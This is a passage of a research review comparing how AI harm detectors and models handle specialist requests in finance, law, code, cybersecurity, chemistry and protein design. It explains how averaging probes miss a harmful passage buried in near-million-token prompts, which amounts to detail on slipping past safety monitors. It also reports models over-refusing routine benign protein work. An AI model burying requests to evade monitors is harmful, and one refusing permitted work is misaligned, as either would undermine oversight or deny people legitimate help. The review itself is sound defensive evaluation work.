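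The harmful requests aren't all hard either, even though GPT-4o was told to avoid obvious words. Choi and colleagues tested four general guardrail models and found that all four were right on the same 61 per cent of test requests, while at least three were wrong on 14 per cent. Many of the published examples contain an everyday verb that reveals the purpose, as in "evade" call monitoring or "mislead" healthcare providers. Even the haircut example contains "obscure", so a detector could flag it from that verb alone, without using the meaning of "haircut".

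### What the specialist training data added

If general detectors miss specialist harm because their training data lacks specialist text, adding such text should reduce those misses. Choi and colleagues trained ExpGuard on 19,907 specialist items and 36,746 general ones, then retrained it without the specialist items. F1 on specialist requests fell from 93.3 to 85.3, close to WildGuard's 84.4. On the public sets, average F1 on requests fell from 85.7 to 85.1.

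Without the specialist data, F1 on specialist answers fell only from 92.7 to 92.0. When the researchers trained the full model three times from different random starting points, its score on answers varied between 91.4 and 93.3, so the drop could easily be chance. The drop may be small because an answer spells out what the request was for. A detector that can't interpret the term "haircut" may still recognise several paragraphs of advice about misleading an auditor. Another possible reason is that the harmless answers include refusals that a language model wrote to order, which a detector can recognise without specialist knowledge. The ablation doesn't distinguish these two explanations.

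Specialist training data contributed little to ExpGuard's 15.3-point lead over WildGuard on specialist answers, since ExpGuard would still have led by 14.6 points without it. Some of the lead came from the underlying model, because ExpGuard lost 3.6 points on answers when the researchers rebuilt it on the model WildGuard uses. ExpGuard also had over three times as many general examples as WildGuard from real conversations and human writers.

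The gain on requests is harder to dismiss. But the detector could have learned the terms themselves from the specialist items, a policy that counts aggressive tax planning as harm, the way GPT-4o writes harmful requests, or some combination of these.

### Training and testing on one pipeline

The specialist training items and the test items add up to the 22,182 that survived filtering, so they come from a single pool, with about eight items per term. GPT-4o wrote both from the same instructions, and the same three language models labelled both. Unless the researchers split the pool by term, a term such as "haircut" could appear in both training and test items. Even with a split by term, ExpGuard could have learned how the labelling models separate harmful from harmless text, while WildGuard, which was trained on other labels, loses points wherever its classifications differ from theirs.

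Harmful and harmless requests also came from different procedures, so they may differ in ways unrelated to harm. A detector that only learned to tell GPT-4o's instructions for wrongdoing from its quiz questions would do well on this test but might do badly with real users.

The results for smaller models are consistent with this worry. Choi and colleagues trained a version of ExpGuard with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It scored 89.6 on specialist requests, higher than every existing detector, including several with five or six times as many parameters, but only 77.9 on public sets. A model that small probably stores less information about finance, medicine and law than the ones it beat. Its score suggests that a detector can do well on this test without much expertise if it has been trained on enough similar examples.

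Other detectors also have an advantage on test sets from their own developers. On the WildGuard test, WildGuard scores 88.7 and ExpGuard scores 86.1. When detectors classify answers, BeaverDam, which its developers trained on BeaverTails data, scores best on BeaverTails, and a classifier from the HarmBench project scores best on HarmBench. ExpGuard's lead of 8.9 points on its own requests is larger than WildGuard's lead on its own test, so this advantage may not explain all of ExpGuard's lead. Checking this would require specialist requests written and labelled by people other than ExpGuard's developers.

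Style alone can change scores by several points. Choi and colleagues had a more capable model write the training answers in place of the original small one, keeping the proportions of harmful and harmless answers the same. F1 on specialist answers rose from 92.7 to 94.5, but the average on public sets fell from 78.5 to 74.3. They attributed the fall to style, because older and smaller models wrote many of the answers in the public sets. Several of the differences between general and specialist text in ExpGuard are no larger than this fall.

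### Cybersecurity and code in PolyGuard

Kang and colleagues built their benchmark, PolyGuard (also called GuardSet-X), from rules instead of terms. A software agent gathered over 150 policy documents, such as platform guidelines, bar association rules and industry security standards, and GPT-4o helped extract more than 1,000 rules from them. Language models with weak safety training then wrote texts that break each rule. A model also wrote a safe counterpart to each text, on the same topic but with the intent reversed.

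The pairing makes the harmless items harder than encyclopaedia questions, because a detector can't score well by recognising the topic. It also keeps the base rate roughly even, so F1 is easier to compare between domains than in ExpGuard. The benchmark has over 100,000 items. The first row below gives the median F1 of the 19 detectors.

| Detector | Social media messages | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity |
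|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of 19 | 49.7 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 44.3 | 80.2 |
| OpenAI text moderation | 11.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 38.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 61.2 | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 73.3 | 75.4 | 52.1 | 63.5 | 85.6 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

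The smallest Llama Guard 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, had an F1 between 46 and 52 in every domain and caught about half of the harmful texts. Random guessing would do about as well on a balanced set.

The median F1 is 30 points higher on cybersecurity than on social media messages. WildGuard caught 86 per cent of harmful cybersecurity texts and 85 per cent of harmful messages, while the larger Llama Guard 3 caught 70 per cent of the cybersecurity texts and 49 per cent of the messages. But in code generation, which is just as technical as cybersecurity, WildGuard caught 50 per cent of harmful texts and Llama Guard 3 caught 7.5 per cent.

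The policies behind the two domains may explain much of the difference. PolyGuard's cybersecurity rules cover malware, phishing and attacks on computer systems, which general safety policies usually forbid in some form. Its code rules draw partly on industry catalogues of software weaknesses, and developers would have little reason to include insecure programming in a general policy about harmful conversation. If vocabulary were the main obstacle, detectors should struggle with both domains. The cybersecurity items may also be more blatant.

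PolyGuard also found that detectors passed harmful texts more often than they flagged safe ones, which fits the higher miss rates in ExpGuard. The detectors did better on conversations than on single requests. In PolyGuard's conversations the user's intent emerges over several turns, so this result fits the view that missing context causes some of the errors. But a conversation also gives the detector more text in which to find something alarming.

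Newer detectors weren't reliably better. On items about the EU's AI Act, Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 and Llama Guard 4 scored 5.3. Kang and colleagues found that successive versions of Llama Guard covered more kinds of risk but sometimes did worse on common ones, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

### Chemistry and biology in SOSBench

Neither benchmark has a domain for chemistry or biology. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *SoSBENCH*, a set of 3,000 harmful requests, with 500 each in chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They took hazardous substances, diseases and technologies from regulations and official lists, then used reference databases to find other names for many of them, so a request might refer to a chemical by its formula or a trade name. A language model wrote most of the final requests, with instructions to make them look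 innocent to a lay reader but harmful to an expert.

Despite those instructions, GPT-4.1 rated 28 per cent of the requests as naming the hazard in plain language, and only 10 per cent as needing professional-level knowledge to understand. Many also have little to do with weapons. The conference version of *SOSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 26 per cent concern unlicensed advice and high-risk decisions and 15 per cent concern misinformation.

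The main results measure models' own answers. GPT-5, prompted with a detailed policy, classified whether each answer broke the rules. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since replaced most of them.

| Model | Biology | Chemistry | Pharmacology | All six fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with reasoning | 5.6% | 15.8% | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.8% | 12.2% | 41.8% | 20.4% |
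| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 31.4% | 85.0% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.4% | 83.4% | 96.4% | 84.9% |

Jiang and colleagues contrast these figures with results on AdvBench, a general set of harmful requests on which models like GPT-4.1 can have a violation rate as low as zero. The gap between the two sets is probably exaggerated. Llama Guard judged the AdvBench answers, while GPT-5 judged the SOSBench answers under a stricter policy. The researchers also screened the SOSBench requests with three small models and discarded those that seemed unlikely to draw a harmful answer from any model. All 3,000 remaining requests are meant to be harmful, so a model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score. SOSBench therefore can't measure how often models refuse harmless questions from students and chemists.

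The differences between fields are more useful because the method was the same for all six. Most models did worst on pharmacology. GPT-5 gave over three times as many violating answers there as in biology or chemistry, though chemistry isn't obviously less technical than pharmacology. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained their models less thoroughly on pharmacology because earlier benchmarks covered it less.

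Specialist knowledge didn't prevent unsafe answers, either. BioMistral, a biomedical model, gave violating answers to 90 per cent of the biology requests. It had little safety training, so this result doesn't show how well a detector with the same knowledge would do. Jiang and colleagues also asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the terms in the requests. Most of the safe answers came from models that answered yes. If those self-reports are accurate, most of the safe answers were refusals by models that had the relevant knowledge.

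A smaller experiment in the same study did test separate detectors. To choose a judge for the benchmark, Jiang and colleagues took 1,200 science requests with answers from six models, half of which Llama Guard had labelled safe and half unsafe. They labelled the answers themselves without looking at Llama Guard's labels, and dropped any they were unsure about. Measured against their labels, OpenAI Moderation had an F1 of 7.9, WildGuard 50.9, Llama Guard 85.8 and the GPT-5 judge 88.2.

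The study reports accuracy and F1 for each detector. Together, these figures imply that about 57 per cent of the answers were harmful, and that WildGuard missed about 65 per cent of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged at most 4 per cent of the harmless ones. In Choi and colleagues' study, WildGuard's average miss rate for answers was 24 per cent on public sets and 37 per cent on the specialist test. Llama Guard missed only about 20 per cent of the harmful science answers.

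This benchmark is the closest of the three to a direct test for chemistry and biology, and its results suggest that a general detector can miss far more harm in scientific answers than in general ones. However, the figures pool six subjects, so the rate for chemistry alone could be quite different. Llama Guard also had an advantage, because the researchers had used Llama Guard 3 to decide which requests could draw harmful answers. WildGuard's developers defined harm differently from Jiang and colleagues, whose judging policy treats almost any direct compliance with a harmful request as a violation, even if the answer is only partly correct or is framed as educational. Specialists don't always agree about such cases.

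### Why the subject alone doesn't explain a score

ExpGuard and PolyGuard both include finance and law, and they test several of the same detectors. A detector's scores on the same subject can differ widely between the two, so the subject alone doesn't determine how well it does. The scores on finance were similar for some detectors. ShieldGemma got 2.4 on ExpGuard's financial requests and 1.9 on PolyGuard's, and WildGuard got 84.8 and 86.5. But on law, the defensive Aegis-Guard scored 85.7 in ExpGuard and 52.1 in PolyGuard, and Llama Guard 3 scored 67.5 and 44.2. The base rates are too similar to account for gaps of 20 or 30 points, but the items differ in which acts count as harmful, how openly the request states its purpose, and how closely the harmless texts resemble the harmful ones.

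Such comparisons can show operators that a particular detector, at its default settings, misses much of a particular kind of specialist harm. ShieldGemma's results in finance are a clear example, since two teams found nearly the same failure with different data. The comparisons also show that general detectors don't always get worse when text becomes technical. But they can't show that technical words cause the errors, because the policy and writing style change along with the vocabulary. To isolate the effect of vocabulary, a researcher would have to test the same requests paraphrased in plain words.

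## Controlled tests of technical vocabulary

Researchers have run that test in two ways. Some keep an alarming word but change its meaning, so that "kill" refers to a computer process in one request and a person in another. Others keep the task but change its object, such as the protein a drug must bind. The earliest evidence is less controlled than either and comes from detectors of abuse and hate speech in online comments.

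### Code reviews and chess

Programmers use words such as "kill", "execute" and "dead" in technical senses. In *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020) tested five toxicity detectors, which flag insults, threats and obscenity, on 6,533 comments from code reviews, where programmers check each other's changes, and 4,140 messages from a developers' chat room. Four of the detectors were general. The fifth, STRUDEL, is for software projects and combines the score of Google's general Perspective API with a measure of politeness. Two of the researchers independently labelled all the programmers' texts, agreed on about nine in ten, and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers also ran the detectors on 3,000 general online comments.

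The error rates below follow from the study's precision and recall. In each pair, the first figure is for general comments and the second for code reviews.

| Detector | Miss rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 1 → 24 | 15 → 29 | 0.83 → 0.47 |
| STRUDEL | 1 → 14 | 18 → 41 | 0.81 → 0.45 |
| DPCNN | 17 → 72 | 5 → 3 | 0.78 → 0.26 |
| BERT with fast.ai | 17 → 75 | 5 → 3 | 0.78 → 0.22 |
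| Hate Speech Detection | 57 → 95 | 3 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.05 |

All five detectors did worse on chat messages, and worst on code reviews. Misread jargon explains only some of this. Detectors wrongly flagged harmless mentions of "dead code" and a "dummy" file, and a programmer's apology for a "stupid question". But the false positive rate rose only for Perspective and for STRUDEL, which uses Perspective's score. The other three flagged fewer harmless comments than before and missed far more toxic ones. Sarker and colleagues found that most of the detectors caught swearing reliably. The code reviews contained less swearing than the chat messages, so their politer tone may have caused many of the misses.

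The sampling also partly explains the two high false positive rates. Because toxic reviews are rare, the researchers sampled every comment that Perspective scored above 0.5. Those comments made up about half of the sample but only 0.24 per cent of the 1.34 million comments collected. Perspective's false positive rate on ordinary code reviews can therefore hardly have been above a quarter of one per cent.

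When the researchers retrained DPCNN on some of the code reviews and tested it on others, its F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.88. As with ExpGuard, some of the gain may come from learning the researchers' labelling rules or the tone of the texts rather than the vocabulary. Ignoring words like "kill" wouldn't have worked, because they also appeared in real abuse in the same data. Sarker's group later built ToxiCR, a detector specifically for code reviews. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes more recent attempts to use large language models for the same task.

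Chess terms such as "black", "white" and "attack" also have other meanings outside the game. In June 2020 YouTube blocked a chess channel for "harmful and dangerous" content, then restored it within 24 hours without giving a specific reason. The channel's owner suspected that talk of black against white had caused the block. In *Are Chess Discussions Racist?*, Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh (2020) ran two hate-speech detectors on 681,995 comments from five chess channels. The detector trained on Twitter posts flagged 1.25 per cent of the comments, and the one trained on a white supremacist forum flagged 0.43 per cent. The researchers read 1,000 of the flagged comments and judged 82.4 per cent harmless, 11.9 per cent hateful and the rest unclear.

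The detectors still had low false positive rates, estimated from smaller samples for each detector at about 1.1 and 0.4 per cent of all the comments. But hate speech is probably so rare on chess channels that most flags were wrong even at those rates. Sarkar and KhudaBukhsh suspected that words like "black" and "attack" caused the wrong flags, but they didn't remove the words to see whether the flags disappeared. They also didn't measure the detectors' errors on comments about other subjects, so the study can't show that chess made either detector worse.

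### Safe requests with alarming words

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) used a tighter control: 250 safe requests containing words that usually suggest danger, and 200 unsafe ones made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For instance, "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". A model that reacted only to the word "kill" would refuse both. The study measured models' own refusals, not the output of a separate detector, and the researchers classified every answer by hand.

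Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, fully refused 38 per cent of the safe requests and partly refused another 22 per cent when it ran with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request). It fully refused 99.5 per cent of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 fully refused 6 per cent of the safe requests and 97.5 per cent of the unsafe ones.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to particular words. The paired requests support this only in part, because Llama 2 refused the unsafe versions much more often than the safe ones. Two other results suggest that strictness mattered as well as vocabulary. Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 requests that placed an alarming act in a safe setting, such as a video game, but its answers mostly acknowledged the setting, so it had not misread the requests. When the researchers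 removed the system prompt, full refusals of safe requests fell from 38 to 14 per cent, although the model's knowledge of what the words mean had not changed.

A later test, OR-Bench, took the same approach with 80,000 requests and found that models with stronger safety behaviour also tended to refuse more harmless requests, as Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) recount in *RefusalBench*. But both tests consist mainly of everyday language. The closest equivalent for specialist vocabulary is *RefusalBench*, which covers protein design.

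### One task, three proteins

RefusalBench has 141 requests in 47 sets of three, and each set poses the same task for different target proteins. One task is to design a "binder", a protein that attaches to the target. The tasks fall into eight groups, including predicting a protein's structure, designing enzymes and writing scripts to analyse data. In the benign version, the target is a human protein with no known biosecurity concern. In the borderline version, it comes from a pathogen that requires high containment or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use version involves a toxin, or a protein from an organism that requires the highest containment or is subject to special US controls.

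Weidener and colleagues sent each request five times to each of 19 models, with the same short system prompt. A panel of language models graded the responses on a scale from full help to outright refusal. The paper defines refusal in more than one way. The figures below use the definition from its main results, which includes responses that declined the task or deflected to a different one.

The researchers also prepared 15 requests that any safe model should refuse. The stated goal of each request is to make something more harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose. The texts are not public.

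Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 94.6 per cent for Kimi K2.6, according to the paper's abstract and main table. A passage in the body gives 0.6 and 94.9 per cent instead. The next table shows seven of the 19 models. For J, dual-use requests count as harmful and benign ones as harmless.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Overall | J | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
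| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.04 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 0.23 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 75.0% | 0.67 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.30 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.79 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.13 | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.00 | 1.3% |

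### Why the refusal rate misranks models

The three groups of requests are the same size, so the overall refusal rate is the average of their refusal rates. Refusing a benign request raises that average as much as refusing a dual-use one, but it lowers J. Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate but barely distinguished between human proteins and dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the seventh-highest refusal rate and the best J, at 0.787.

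Anthropic's Claude Opus models show the same problem over time. The overall refusal rate rose from 75 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 91 per cent for Opus 4.7, but J fell by 65 per cent. Opus 4.7 consistently refused 23 requests that Opus 4.6 had answered, and 21 of them were benign. The test couldn't have shown any improvement on dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them.

J also has a weakness, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use request as correct. The paper's example asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, as part of a research programme, and such a protein might be useful as a treatment. Weidener and colleagues describe the dual-use requests as having a legitimate research context, and acknowledge that independent experts would need to judge whether refusals of borderline requests were justified.

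Replacing the dual-use requests with the 15 openly harmful ones changes the ranking. J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the second-best score after Grok 4.20, and from 0.06 to 0.89 for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. If the dual-use requests are legitimate, Gemini's low refusal rate on them is a strength. But 64 per cent of its answers to them gave some help while leaving out important parts or adding caveats, and the refusal rate counts these answers as full help.

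### Words that give away the risk level

Weidener and colleagues say that a vocabulary check found no technical keyword confined to one risk level. Their printed dual-use example makes this doubtful. It describes the target as a "toxin" and a "select agent", the US government's term for certain pathogens and toxins under special controls. The matching human-protein request contains neither term. The claim could still be literally true if both terms also appear in some borderline requests, or if the check ignored descriptions of the target. But the sorting rules put proteins with a select-agent flag or a toxin label in the dual-use group, so the terms should be much more common there.

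The organism's name is an even clearer sign. Every benign target is human, and the printed benign example includes the words "Homo sapiens". If the other requests follow the same pattern, a detector could get a perfect J of 1 by flagging every request without those words, even if it understood nothing about proteins or what the user wanted to do.

The printed requests also name different software and ask for different binding strengths, so the task varies slightly. These differences probably matter less than the description of the target, but a study of individual words should have removed them.

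The results are evidence against the simplest vocabulary explanation, that models refuse technical language in general. The benign requests contain plenty of jargon, yet 13 of the 19 models refused at most 6 per cent of them. The other six refused between 32 and 92 per cent, so technical terms may still trigger refusals in some models.

The kind of task also affected refusals. When the target was a human protein, the four Claude models together refused 10 per cent of requests to predict a structure, 34 per cent of requests to design a binder and 84 per cent of requests to design an enzyme. Weidener and colleagues had ranked the eight kinds of task in advance by how directly someone could use the output. Refusals mostly rose with that ranking, but the rates printed in the paper give a rank correlation of 0.88, not the 0.976 it reports. The researchers think Anthropic's safeguards respond to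 the practical usefulness of an answer and not just to keywords. But the word "enzyme" could itself have triggered refusals, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not paraphrase requests or remove keywords to test this.

Scripting requests are better evidence that a pathogen's name alone isn't enough to trigger a refusal. The Claude models refused 35 per cent of scripting requests about borderline pathogens but every borderline request in the other seven groups. A filter that blocked the names of dangerous organisms should have refused nearly all the scripting requests. Anthropic may have decided that writing analysis code is less dangerous, or its safeguards may have missed the ones that weren't refused.

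GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, refusing 97 per cent of scripting requests and 57 per cent of structure-prediction requests across all three risk levels. Differences in risk between the tasks can't fully explain two opposite patterns, so at least some of the refusals must come from choices or mistakes in how each company built its safeguards.

### Refusals through a provider's interface

RefusalBench tests services through providers' APIs, and these services can include separate harm detectors. Whenever a Claude model refused one of the 15 openly harmful requests, the response was a notice that the content had been filtered. On the main test, the judging panel attributed 99.8 per cent of Claude refusals to safety policy. This is consistent with a separate filter, although researchers can't tell from the API how much of the behaviour comes from the filter and how much from the model.

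A smaller experiment tested four other system-prompt settings on 36 of the requests. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four. Amazon Nova Pro refused none of the 36 requests under three of the settings, but refused 87 per cent under the fourth, which instructed it to refuse if in doubt. The Claude results again suggest a filter that is little affected by the system prompt.

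Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate for benign requests rose from 42 to 62 per cent with a new system prompt that described the user as a qualified biomedical researcher doing approved work. If missing information about the user had caused the false refusals, this prompt should have reduced them. The experiment had only 12 benign requests, so the increase could be partly chance, but the result gives no sign that a general statement of credentials would solve the problem.

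The main results also have limited precision, because each risk level has only 47 distinct requests. Asking each one five times mostly measures how consistently a model responds. All five authors work at a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and write that they have met such refusals in practice on tasks their field considers routine. That experience helps them understand the problem, but it may also give them an interest in models that refuse less. They published the main requests and the code, which makes their work easier to check.

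### Rewording without changing the risk

In *Forbidden Science*, Noever and McKee (2025) also compared refusals on scientific requests, but without matched versions. They gave four models 512 prompts, 86 per cent of them about controlled substances and the rest about industrial hazards and chemicals for recycling plastic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73 per cent, Grok-2 20 per cent, GPT-3.5-turbo 10 per cent and a Mistral model none. The refusal rates combine legitimate questions with requests for stronger illegal drugs, so Claude's figure could reflect good judgement, excessive caution or both.

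Noever and McKee reworded some requests, replacing "explain" with verbs such as "describe" or "discuss". They sent the Mistral model one, three or five versions at once, and the consistency of its responses fell from 85 to 65 per cent as the number of versions grew. The test changed the number of questions as well as their wording and kept the scientific terms the same, so it provides little evidence about whether technical vocabulary causes refusals.

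None of these studies paraphrased the technical terms. A researcher could take a harmless question about how a vaccine uses an inactivated toxin and rewrite it to ask the same thing without the word "toxin". Requests that specialists consider dangerous would need the same treatment, with specialists checking that each rewrite preserved the meaning. If refusals stayed the same without the word, the detector would be responding to something else in the request, which might be the real risk or another misleading clue. XSTest keeps the alarming word and changes the risk, while RefusalBench changes the risk and some of the words together, so neither can measure how many errors on scientific requests come from vocabulary alone.

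## Experiments on long documents and long conversations

The requests in those tests are a few sentences long. In practice, a programmer may give a model an entire codebase, and a security analyst may discuss one incident with it for an hour. Length makes harm harder to detect in two ways. The harm may be buried, meaning that a lot of harmless text surrounds one plainly harmful passage, or cumulative, meaning that several messages are harmful together but not individually. A detector that receives the whole text has enough information to find buried harm, but one that checks each message separately cannot detect cumulative harm.

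### Tests on requests to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues did the most detailed study of buried harm in a technical field, and their work informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini. They tested detectors that flag when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, for help with cyberattacks.

Cybersecurity specialists selected and labelled the short requests. Some were attacks, and others were hard negatives, such as a question about how a well-known data breach happened or a request to check code for weaknesses. The test also included ordinary coding requests from Google's traffic, with personal information removed.

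The researchers made long prompts by adding openly licensed code on a related subject to a request until the prompt was close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short texts. For each probe design, they trained 100 versions from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data.

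### How averaging loses a harmful passage

The simplest probe averages its token scores. As an invented example, suppose a text contains 100 harmful tokens that each score +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a text whose mean is above 0. For a text of n tokens:

mean = (100 × 5 − (n − 100)) / n = 600/n − 1

The mean is 1 at 300 tokens, and the probe flags the text. The mean falls to 0 at 600 tokens and is negative beyond that. At 900,000 tokens it is −0.9993, close to the −1 that a text with no harmful passage would score.

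Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve this, because the passage raises the mean by only 0.0007, less than the ordinary variation between documents. Even if the token scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, chance alone would typically move the mean by about 0.001.

An attention probe uses a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each token. In the same example, its score stays positive only if each harmful token has more than (n − 100)/500 times the weight of a harmless one. This threshold is 1.8 for a text of 1,000 tokens and about 1,800 for one of 900,000. Training on short texts doesn't require a probe to learn such extreme weights.

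The next table gives results for some of the detectors. In each pair, the first figure is for short prompts and the second for long ones. The harmless prompts here are ordinary coding requests, not hard negatives.

| Detector | Miss rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.69 → 99.13 | 1.05 → 0.5 | 0.85 → 0.00 |
| Attention probe | 9.98 → 87.88 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 0.90 → 0.12 |
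| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 9.40 → 1.34 | 0.6 → 1.17 | 0.90 → 0.97 |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58 → 3.03 | 0.7 → 1.23 | 0.91 → 0.96 |
| Maximum probe, trained as an attention probe | 8.35 → 0.0 | 1.88 → 43.97 | 0.90 → 0.56 |
| Maximum probe, larger version | 9.51 → 0.0 | 1.12 → 82.14 | 0.89 → 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.37 → 55.41 | 0.7 → 0.2 | 0.88 → 0.44 |
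| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.58 → 6.06 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.91 → 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.01 → 13.42 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.84 → 0.86 |

The averaging probe detected almost nothing in long prompts. The attention probe flagged none of the harmless long prompts and missed 88 per cent of the long attacks. These results contradict a passage in which Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe flags too many long texts.

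Prompted classifiers don't average token scores in this way, yet Flash Lite, the smallest of the three, also missed over half of the long attacks. Flash and Pro missed a slightly smaller share of long attacks than of short ones. This difference may not be meaningful, because the researchers built the long attacks from different requests and, judging by the percentages, the test set had only about 231 examples. But the results show that some detectors can handle very long prompts.

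### Why the maximum raises false alarms

A probe can avoid dilution by using the highest token score instead of the mean. In the invented example, the maximum is +5 however long the text is. But every harmless token is then another chance for a false alarm. If each one exceeds the threshold with probability p, independently of the others, the false positive rate for a harmless text of n tokens is:

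1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a one-in-a-million chance of error on each token, its chance of making at least one error is 0.1 per cent over 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent over 900,000. Neighbouring tokens in real text aren't independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the probe still has more chances to be wrong in a longer text.

The two maximum probes in the table missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44 and 82 per cent of the harmless long prompts. Some other versions did much better. One missed 0.4 per cent of the attacks and flagged 7.8 per cent of the harmless prompts.

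Kramár and colleagues got better results by combining the two methods. Their rolling-window probe calculates a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens, then takes the highest of these averages. With equal weights, a window inside the harmful passage averages +5 however long the document is, because the window excludes the rest of the text. If a single harmless token scores +5 among neighbours at −1, its window averages −0.4 and the probe doesn't flag the text. A false alarm would require at least two such tokens within the same ten.

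Training the attention probe on long texts also worked. It cut misses on long attacks from 87.88 to 1.34 per cent, but took 22 times the computing resources. The internal activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't all fit in the processors' memory, so the team had to build a system to move them in and out during training. The rolling-window probe trained only on short texts and missed 3.03 per cent. It had learned to recognise cyberattacks from the same short data as the ordinary attention probe, so most of the attention probe's failure came from how it combined token scores rather than from a lack of knowledge about cybersecurity.

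The long test had no hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Its harmless prompts were ordinary coding requests padded with code. The low false positive rates on long prompts therefore don't show how often a detector would block professional work such as a security review of a whole codebase.

### Harmless security questions

On short requests, Flash wrongly flagged 0.3 per cent of ordinary traffic and 14.09 per cent of hard negatives. For Pro, the figures were 0.2 and 6.71 per cent. Both rates were more than thirty times higher on hard negatives, and length can't explain the difference because all these requests were short.

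Pro flagged fewer hard negatives than Flash because it was more lenient. It also missed nearly twice as many short attacks, and J is 0.77 for both models when the hard negatives serve as the harmless cases. Kramár and colleagues tested eight other sets of instructions for the prompted classifiers on ordinary traffic and short attacks. The alternatives mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and none beat the original on both.

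The rolling-window probe and Flash both missed 8.58 per cent of short attacks, but the probe flagged only 6.71 per cent of the hard negatives, giving it a J of 0.85. Its training data included hard negatives labelled by specialists, so this result fits the prediction that labelled text from the field reduces errors. The evidence is thin, though, because the percentages imply only about 149 hard negatives, of which Flash flagged 21 and the probe 10. The probe may also have learned what kinds of question the specialists tended to select.

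It is also unclear how many of these false alarms a better detector could avoid. Some hard negatives came from learners on security training platforms. If the specialists labeled a question harmless because of where it came from, they used information the detector didn't have.

Some of the false alarms result from a deliberate choice. To set each probe's threshold, the researchers gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate and 2 to the false positive rate on hard negatives. They considered it acceptable to flag a hard negative occasionally. With these weights, people doing legitimate security work are the most likely to be blocked. When the miss rate had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the rolling-window probe flagged only 2.01 per cent of hard negatives but missed 16.71 per cent of short attacks.

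### Conversations that turn harmful

The study also tested synthetic conversations about cybersecurity. The harmful ones begin with harmless or ambiguous requests and escalate until they are explicitly malicious. The harmless ones resemble them but never become malicious. A detector can therefore catch the harmful conversations from their openly malicious messages, without having to recognize harm that shows only when several innocent-looking messages are read together.

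| Detector | Miss rate (%) | False positive rate (%) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 13.51 | 19.67 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 20.85 | 13.11 | 0.66 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 29.34 | 4.92 | 0.66 |
| Rolling-window probe | 26.25 | 11.48 | 0.62 |
| Attention probe | 35.91 | 3.28 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 27.41 | 14.75 | 0.58 |
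| Linear probe, average | 63.32 | 8.20 | 0.28 |
| Maximum probe, trained as an attention probe | 2.70 | 70.49 | 0.27 |

All eight detectors had a lower J here than on short attacks and hard negatives. The averaging probe missed almost two-thirds of the harmful conversations, perhaps because the harmless early messages diluted the later ones. The maximum probe flagged 70 per cent of the harmless conversations, though it had flagged under 2 per cent of ordinary short requests. A long discussion of security probably contains many moments that look alarming in isolation.

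The training data included only 41 harmful conversations of this kind, so the probes had few harmful examples to learn from. The comparison with short requests is also imperfect, because specialists selected the short requests while the conversations were synthetic. Judging from the percentages, there were about 61 harmless conversations, so each false positive adds 1.6 points to the rate.

### Consulting a language model when the probe is unsure

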